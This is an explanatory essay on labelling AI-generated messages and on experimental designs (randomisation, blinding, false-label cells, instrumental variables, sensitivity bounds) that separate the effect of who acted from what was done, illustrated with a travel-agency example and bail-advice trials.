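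Under these rules, people won't always know that a message came from an AI. Clients must know when they are chatting with the travel agency's program, but that duty doesn't obviously apply if the employee pastes the program's draft into her own email, because the client is dealing with her. A machine-readable mark may also be invisible to the reader. And because of the exception for editorial responsibility, a newspaper article without a label may still have been written by an AI.

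### A right with measured costs

Many people think they are entitled to know when a message comes from an AI. Gomez cites a survey by the communications company Twilio in which 76 percent of consumers wanted an AI to identify itself at the start. Knowing the author also helps people decide how much to rely on a message and whom to hold responsible for it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that covert influence is objectionable because it conceals its purpose, so a label that names only the source leaves out the purpose, which matters most.

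The case against disclosure is that people who are honest about using AI can lose others' trust, and good advice may be ignored. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, and *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes a study in which labeling news headlines "AI-generated" made them seem less accurate, even when they were true or written by a human.

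The effects of disclosure don't all count equally against it. If a customer declines to buy once a chatbot identifies itself, the seller loses a sale, but the customer may be no worse off. A patient who rejects correct advice because it came from an AI is worse off, but isn't necessarily being irrational. Researchers know that the advice is the same whether it is labeled as AI or human, but a patient usually can't check it and has to judge by the source.

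Companies can try to reduce the penalty while still disclosing that the author is an AI. Late disclosure worked in the 2019 sales experiment, but the AI Act requires disclosure by the first interaction at the latest. Involving a doctor doesn't reliably remove the penalty. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports that people trusted doctors with AI support as much as doctors alone in some experiments and less in others. Explaining the advice may help more, since Landrum and colleagues found that people resist counterintuitive advice from any source.

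A company should test its AI system with the same label that users will see. A trial that hides the AI's authorship measures only how people respond to the words, and they may respond differently when the product has to disclose that an AI wrote them.

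## Measuring the effect of who acted

A trial that uses a product's real label shows how well the product will do, but not how much of the result comes from the label. Measuring that requires separating the effects of the actions' content, their attribution, and the mix of cases.

### Splitting the gap into three parts

Let $m(o, \ell, c)$ be the average success rate when $o$ produces the action, people hear that it came from $\ell$, and the cases are those that $c$ usually handles. Each of the three can be H for the human or A for the AI. In ordinary operation, each party works on its own cases under its own name, so the records show only $m(H,H,H)$ and $m(A,A,A)$. The gap between them is the sum of three differences:

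$$\underbrace{m(H,H,H)-m(H,H,A)}_{\text{cases}}+\underbrace{m(H,H,A)-m(A,H,A)}_{\text{content}}+\underbrace{m(A,H,A)-m(A,A,A)}_{\text{attribution}}$$

Only the attribution part violates causal neutrality. The two middle averages can't be measured in ordinary operation, because they require the human to handle the AI's cases and the AI's text to go out under the human's name. An experimenter has to create both conditions.

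Suppose the travel agency does this with the clients its program usually serves and counts a message as a success if the client accepts the recommendation.

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 70% | 62% |
| AI text | 68% | 60% |

Changing the label from human to AI lowers the result by 8 points, regardless of who wrote the text. Replacing human-written text with AI-written text lowers it by 2 points under either label. The raw 10-point gap between honestly labelled messages is therefore made up of 8 points from attribution and 2 from content.

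The agency's ordinary records could still show the program ahead. If the employee handles the difficult clients and succeeds with 55 percent of them, the recorded gap is 55 − 60 = −5 points. This gap is the sum of −15 points from the mix of cases (55 − 70), +2 from content and +8 from attribution.

Placebo research uses the same layout, with a drug or a placebo in place of the text and what participants are told about it in place of the label. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* describes the layout's traditional use with caffeine, nicotine and alcohol, and explains that it can also test whether the effects of the drug and the description are additive.

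The effects of content and attribution add up in the agency's table, but they need not. If AI text labelled human succeeded only 66 percent of the time, the AI label would lower the success rate by 8 points on human text and 6 on AI text. The split would then depend on the order of the steps. Changing the text first gives 4 points for content and 6 for attribution, while changing the label first gives 2 for content and 8 for attribution. In that case, the experimenter should report all four cells rather than a single split.

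Small effects take large experiments to detect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of $p < 0.005$ for new claims about AI's effects. At that threshold, the agency would need about 1,900 messages for an 80 percent chance of detecting the 8-point effect of attribution, and about 30,000 for the 2-point effect of content. Testing whether two effects add together takes about four times as many messages as detecting a single effect of the same size.

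The same design can test the human who shares the decisions. An experimenter gives her a half-finished case and tells her sometimes that a colleague did the earlier steps and sometimes that the program did. The experimenter names a colleague rather than her because she would remember her own work.

### Letting chance assign the cases

To remove the difference in cases, an agency has to assign them at random. The procedure can be simple. In a Wisconsin trial of an algorithm that advises judges on bail, a clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and the judge saw the algorithm's output only for even numbers. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that only the clerk knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group. An agency could use the last digit of a request's number to decide whether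 the employee or the program answers it.

Full random assignment is often too risky, because it gives the program cases it is unfit to decide. A cheaper option is to keep sending the hard cases to the human and also ask her about a random sample of the others. Suppose a system has 8,000 easy cases and 2,000 hard ones. It asks the expert about all the hard cases and a random 5 percent of the easy ones, which makes 400. If she gets 70 percent of the hard cases and 95 percent of the easy ones right, her raw score is

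$$\frac{1{,}400 + 380}{2{,}400} \approx 74\%.$$

Each randomly chosen easy case stands for 20 like it, so her accuracy on the whole mix is

$$\frac{1{,}400 + 20 \times 380}{10{,}000} = 90\%.$$

She should not know which cases came to her at random, or she may treat them differently. The log must also store the probability of asking, because the factor of 20 comes from it.

Palomba and colleagues compare cases on either side of a threshold because they consider it impractical to assume that a system defers at random. That is a fair objection to choosing every case by lottery, but a weaker one to a 5 percent sample of easy cases, which takes some of the expert's time and puts nobody at risk. The sample can't show how the program would do on the hard cases. If all that matters is whether the answer is correct, the owner can test this by running the program on those cases without using its answers.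 When the outcome depends on how a client reacts, the owner can't learn about it from unused answers.

### Blinding people through a single channel

Random assignment does not separate the effects of content and attribution. One way to separate them is to send both parties' work through the same channel, so that recipients can't tell who produced it. Any remaining difference is then due to content.

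*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 3,495 ultrasound recordings of the heart. Either an AI or a sonographer, the technician who normally does this work, first estimated how well the heart was pumping. A cardiologist then saw the estimate in the hospital's usual reporting software and could correct it. Cardiologists substantially changed 16.8 percent of the AI's estimates and 27.2 percent of the sonographers'.

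The researchers also asked the cardiologists to guess who had made each estimate. They guessed right 32.3 percent of the time and wrong 24.2 percent, and were unsure about the rest. Bang's blinding index summarises such guesses within each group:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{right guesses} - \text{wrong guesses}}{\text{all cases, including unsure}}$$

An index of 0 means perfect blinding, and researchers usually accept values between −0.2 and 0.2. Here it was 0.075 in one group and 0.088 in the other. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists reviewed findings from an AI or from junior colleagues. The index was 0.007 for the AI's findings and −0.031 for the colleagues'. The two groups' figures need to be read together, because if everyone always guessed "human", the index would be 1 for the human's work and −1 for the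 AI's, even though nobody could tell them apart.

The researchers in the heart study restricted the AI's output to keep the study blinded. The AI could have marked every heartbeat in a recording, but no sonographer has time to do that, so the extra marks would have revealed which assessments came from the AI. The researchers therefore showed only one marked heartbeat and measured the effect of this restricted version. A hospital that used the full version would change both the action and who took it.

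Evaluators of written work should follow similar rules. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stripping metadata from the outputs, shuffling their order, and using graders who have no other part in the study. It also recommends reporting separately whether participants, staff, graders and analysts knew who was in which group.

### When style defeats the blinding

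Text can reveal its author without metadata. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that such people, without training, identify AI-generated text very accurately from its vocabulary, sentence structure, tone and lack of originality.

Suppose the agency removes all labels. If no client could tell the sources apart, human text might succeed 66 percent of the time and AI text 64 percent, and the agency would correctly measure a content effect of 2 points. But if half the clients recognise the source from the style and react as they would to a label, the rates become 68 and 62 percent. The agency would then report a content effect of 6 points, although 4 of those points come from attribution.

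False labels have a similar problem when people don't believe them. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, researchers recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated faces. A signal associated with re-evaluation was stronger when a face had a false label than when it had none. The researchers had picked AI faces that people in an earlier test agreed looked artificial, so some participants may have noticed that the false labels didn't match the faces.

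If a quarter of the agency's clients see through a false label and respond to the true source, the success rate of AI text labelled human drops from 68 to 66 percent, and that of human text labelled AI rises from 62 to 64 percent. The table then shows a content effect of 4 points and an attribution effect of 6. The effects still add up exactly, so the agency could not detect the error from the four success rates alone.

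Asking clients who they think wrote the message can correct for this. In the example, the label changes the beliefs of 75 percent of clients, so the effect of believing that an AI wrote the message is 6 / 0.75 = 8 points. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the same method, instrumental variables, to estimate the effects of features that readers perceive in a text. The method assumes that the label affects clients only by changing what they believe about the author. The paper also assumes that a researcher can change one feature without changing the rest of the text. This may not hold if clients recognize the author by style, because an editor who disguises the style also changes the message.

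### Advice that acts only through the human's decision

In the bail trials, the AI only advises the judge, who makes the decision. Imai and colleagues assume, as Ben-Michael and colleagues do, that the advice can affect an arrestee's behaviour only by changing the judge's decision. Statisticians call this an exclusion restriction. Ben-Michael and colleagues use it to address the selective labels problem. Nobody can count the judge's unnecessary bail decisions, because nobody sees how those arrestees would have behaved without bail, but the assumption makes it possible to count how many such decisions the advice prevents.

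Suppose there are 1,000 arrestees in each group. Without the advice, the judge releases 600 people without bail, of whom 450 behave well and 150 commit a new crime. With the advice, she releases 630 without bail, of whom 490 behave well and 140 commit a new crime. Because the groups were assigned at random, about the same number of people in each would behave well if released. With the advice, the judge releases 40 more of these people without bail, so 40 fewer must have been given bail unnecessarily. She also makes 10 fewer mistaken releases, so the advice prevents 50 errors per 1,000 cases.

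Now suppose the advice changes none of her decisions, but she tells arrestees what the algorithm predicted, and the warning deters 20 of the 150 from committing a new crime. Of the 600 people she releases, 470 now behave well. An analyst who relies on the exclusion restriction will count 20 fewer mistaken releases and 20 fewer unnecessary bail decisions. The judge will appear to have made 40 fewer errors, even though her decisions did not change.

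The assumption can fail even if the judge says nothing about the algorithm. Imai and colleagues point out that their analysis ignores the conditions of release, such as monitoring, which the advice may influence. Two arrestees with the same recorded decision may then face different conditions. Recording the conditions as part of the decision would solve this but require more data for each kind of decision.

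A later trial in Utah made it harder for the advice to reach arrestees directly. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges decided from files without a live hearing, so they could not mention the algorithm in court. The trial randomly assigned defendants rather than cases, so a person arrested twice stayed in the same group. The analysis also distinguishes four decisions, from release to detention without bail, which leaves less room for hidden differences within each.

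Some researchers use randomly provided advice to estimate the effect of the decision itself, dividing the change in outcomes by the change in decisions. *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023) notes that if exclusion fails, meaning the advice also affects outcomes directly, the estimate wrongly includes that direct effect. The division also magnifies the error. If the advice changes 5 percent of decisions, a direct effect of 1 point adds 20 points to the estimated effect of the decision.

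### Bounds for a leak that remains

Sometimes nobody can hide who acted, so an experiment with labels is impossible. The operator should at least record who produced each action, what the other people involved saw or heard about its source, and how the case came to the human or the AI. With this log, an analyst can estimate separate success rates for the human and the AI. The log can't show what would have happened if the AI had acted in the human's cases, but an analyst can put bounds on it.

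Suppose a program sends 60 percent of an agency's messages and succeeds with 66 percent of them. The employee sends the rest and succeeds with 55 percent. The agency wants to know the overall success rate if the program sent everything. With no assumptions, the program's success rate on the employee's cases could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the answer lies between

$$0.6 \times 0.66 + 0.4 \times 0 = 39.6\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6 \times 0.66 + 0.4 \times 1 = 79.6\%.$$

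This range is too wide to be useful. But suppose the program would send her clients the same messages word for word, so that only the clients' response to the sender could make a difference. If that response changes the success rate by at most $\delta$, the overall rate lies within

$$0.6 \times 0.66 + 0.4 \times (0.55 \pm \delta).$$

With $\delta$ at 8 points, the range is 58.4 to 64.8 percent. If the environment were neutral, $\delta$ would be 0 and the answer would be 61.6 percent.

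The analyst can't estimate $\delta$ from the data, and so has to take it from experiments elsewhere or report the result for several values. Reporting the value of $\delta$ at which the conclusion changes also helps. For example, if the agency would switch to the program only if its success rate were at least 60 percent, the switch is safe as long as clients' response to the sender lowers the rate by no more than 4 percentage points.

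Statisticians have worked out similar ranges for trials in which the exclusion restriction is doubtful. *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (2026) considers assumptions between none at all and exact exclusion. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) derives sharp bounds, meaning the narrowest that the data and the assumptions allow, for a given amount of violation. Even a small violation matters. In the bail example, if the advice could directly change the behaviour of 10 released people per 1,000 cases, the estimated change in the judge's errors could be off by 20.

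### The ethics of false labels

Two of the four cells in the agency's table require a lie. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, reject the defence that this is no worse than an ordinary placebo trial. In an ordinary trial, participants know that they may receive either the drug or a placebo, and the researchers withhold only which one. Researchers who tell participants that a placebo is a drug are lying to them. Miller and colleagues knew of no trial that had used the full design on patients.

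They propose "authorized deception", in which participants learn beforehand that the researchers have misdescribed some part of the study, agree to take part anyway, and learn the truth at the end. They cite limited evidence, from experiments with psychology students, that this warning need not bias the results. A warning seems riskier in a study of AI labels, because participants who expect deception will probably suspect the label first.

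Researchers can also keep participants from comparing labels. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), each person saw the same literary texts with either no labels, true labels or reversed labels, and those without labels saw no mention of AI. This made the manipulation harder to notice, but the reversed group still saw false labels.

Some designs avoid lying. *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023) compared true labels with no labels on messages about vaping. In the agency's example, this would give the right answer if clients couldn't recognise the source without a label. Another design truthfully tells one group that people wrote nine in ten of its messages, and another group that people wrote one in ten. Each group then receives both kinds of text under the same description. If clients respond in proportion to the stated share, an 8-point effect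 of the label would appear as 6.4 points.

Researchers have less freedom outside the laboratory. In the European Union, a live service that told its users a chatbot was a person could break the disclosure rules, even if the test had scientific value.

### Effects that change with experience

All these designs measure how people respond during the study. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) argue that the study itself can change how people respond. In their model, judges follow an algorithm more often as they see more of its advice, and less often if it flags too many people as high-risk or they see it make mistakes.

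In one version, a judge ignores the advice until she has seen it in more than a certain share of her cases, and then always follows it. If that share is 60 percent, a trial that shows her the advice in half of her cases will find no effect. After a full rollout, she would follow the algorithm whenever they disagree. Imai and colleagues assume that advice in one case doesn't influence decisions in another, and report evidence from Wisconsin that supports this. But the data Raji and Liu discuss cover only one judge, who always saw the advice in about half of the cases, so the trial couldn't show what would happen at a different share.

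The remedy is to randomise twice, first the share of each judge's cases that come with advice, and then which of that judge's cases those are. This requires many judges. An agency could do the same with clients by randomly varying how many messages each client gets from the program.

Clients may also get used to the program or lose patience with it. A company can detect this by continuing to assign a small share of cases at random after the trial ends. However, by the same standard as before, detecting a fall in the attribution effect from 8 points to 4 would take about 15,000 messages in each of the two periods.
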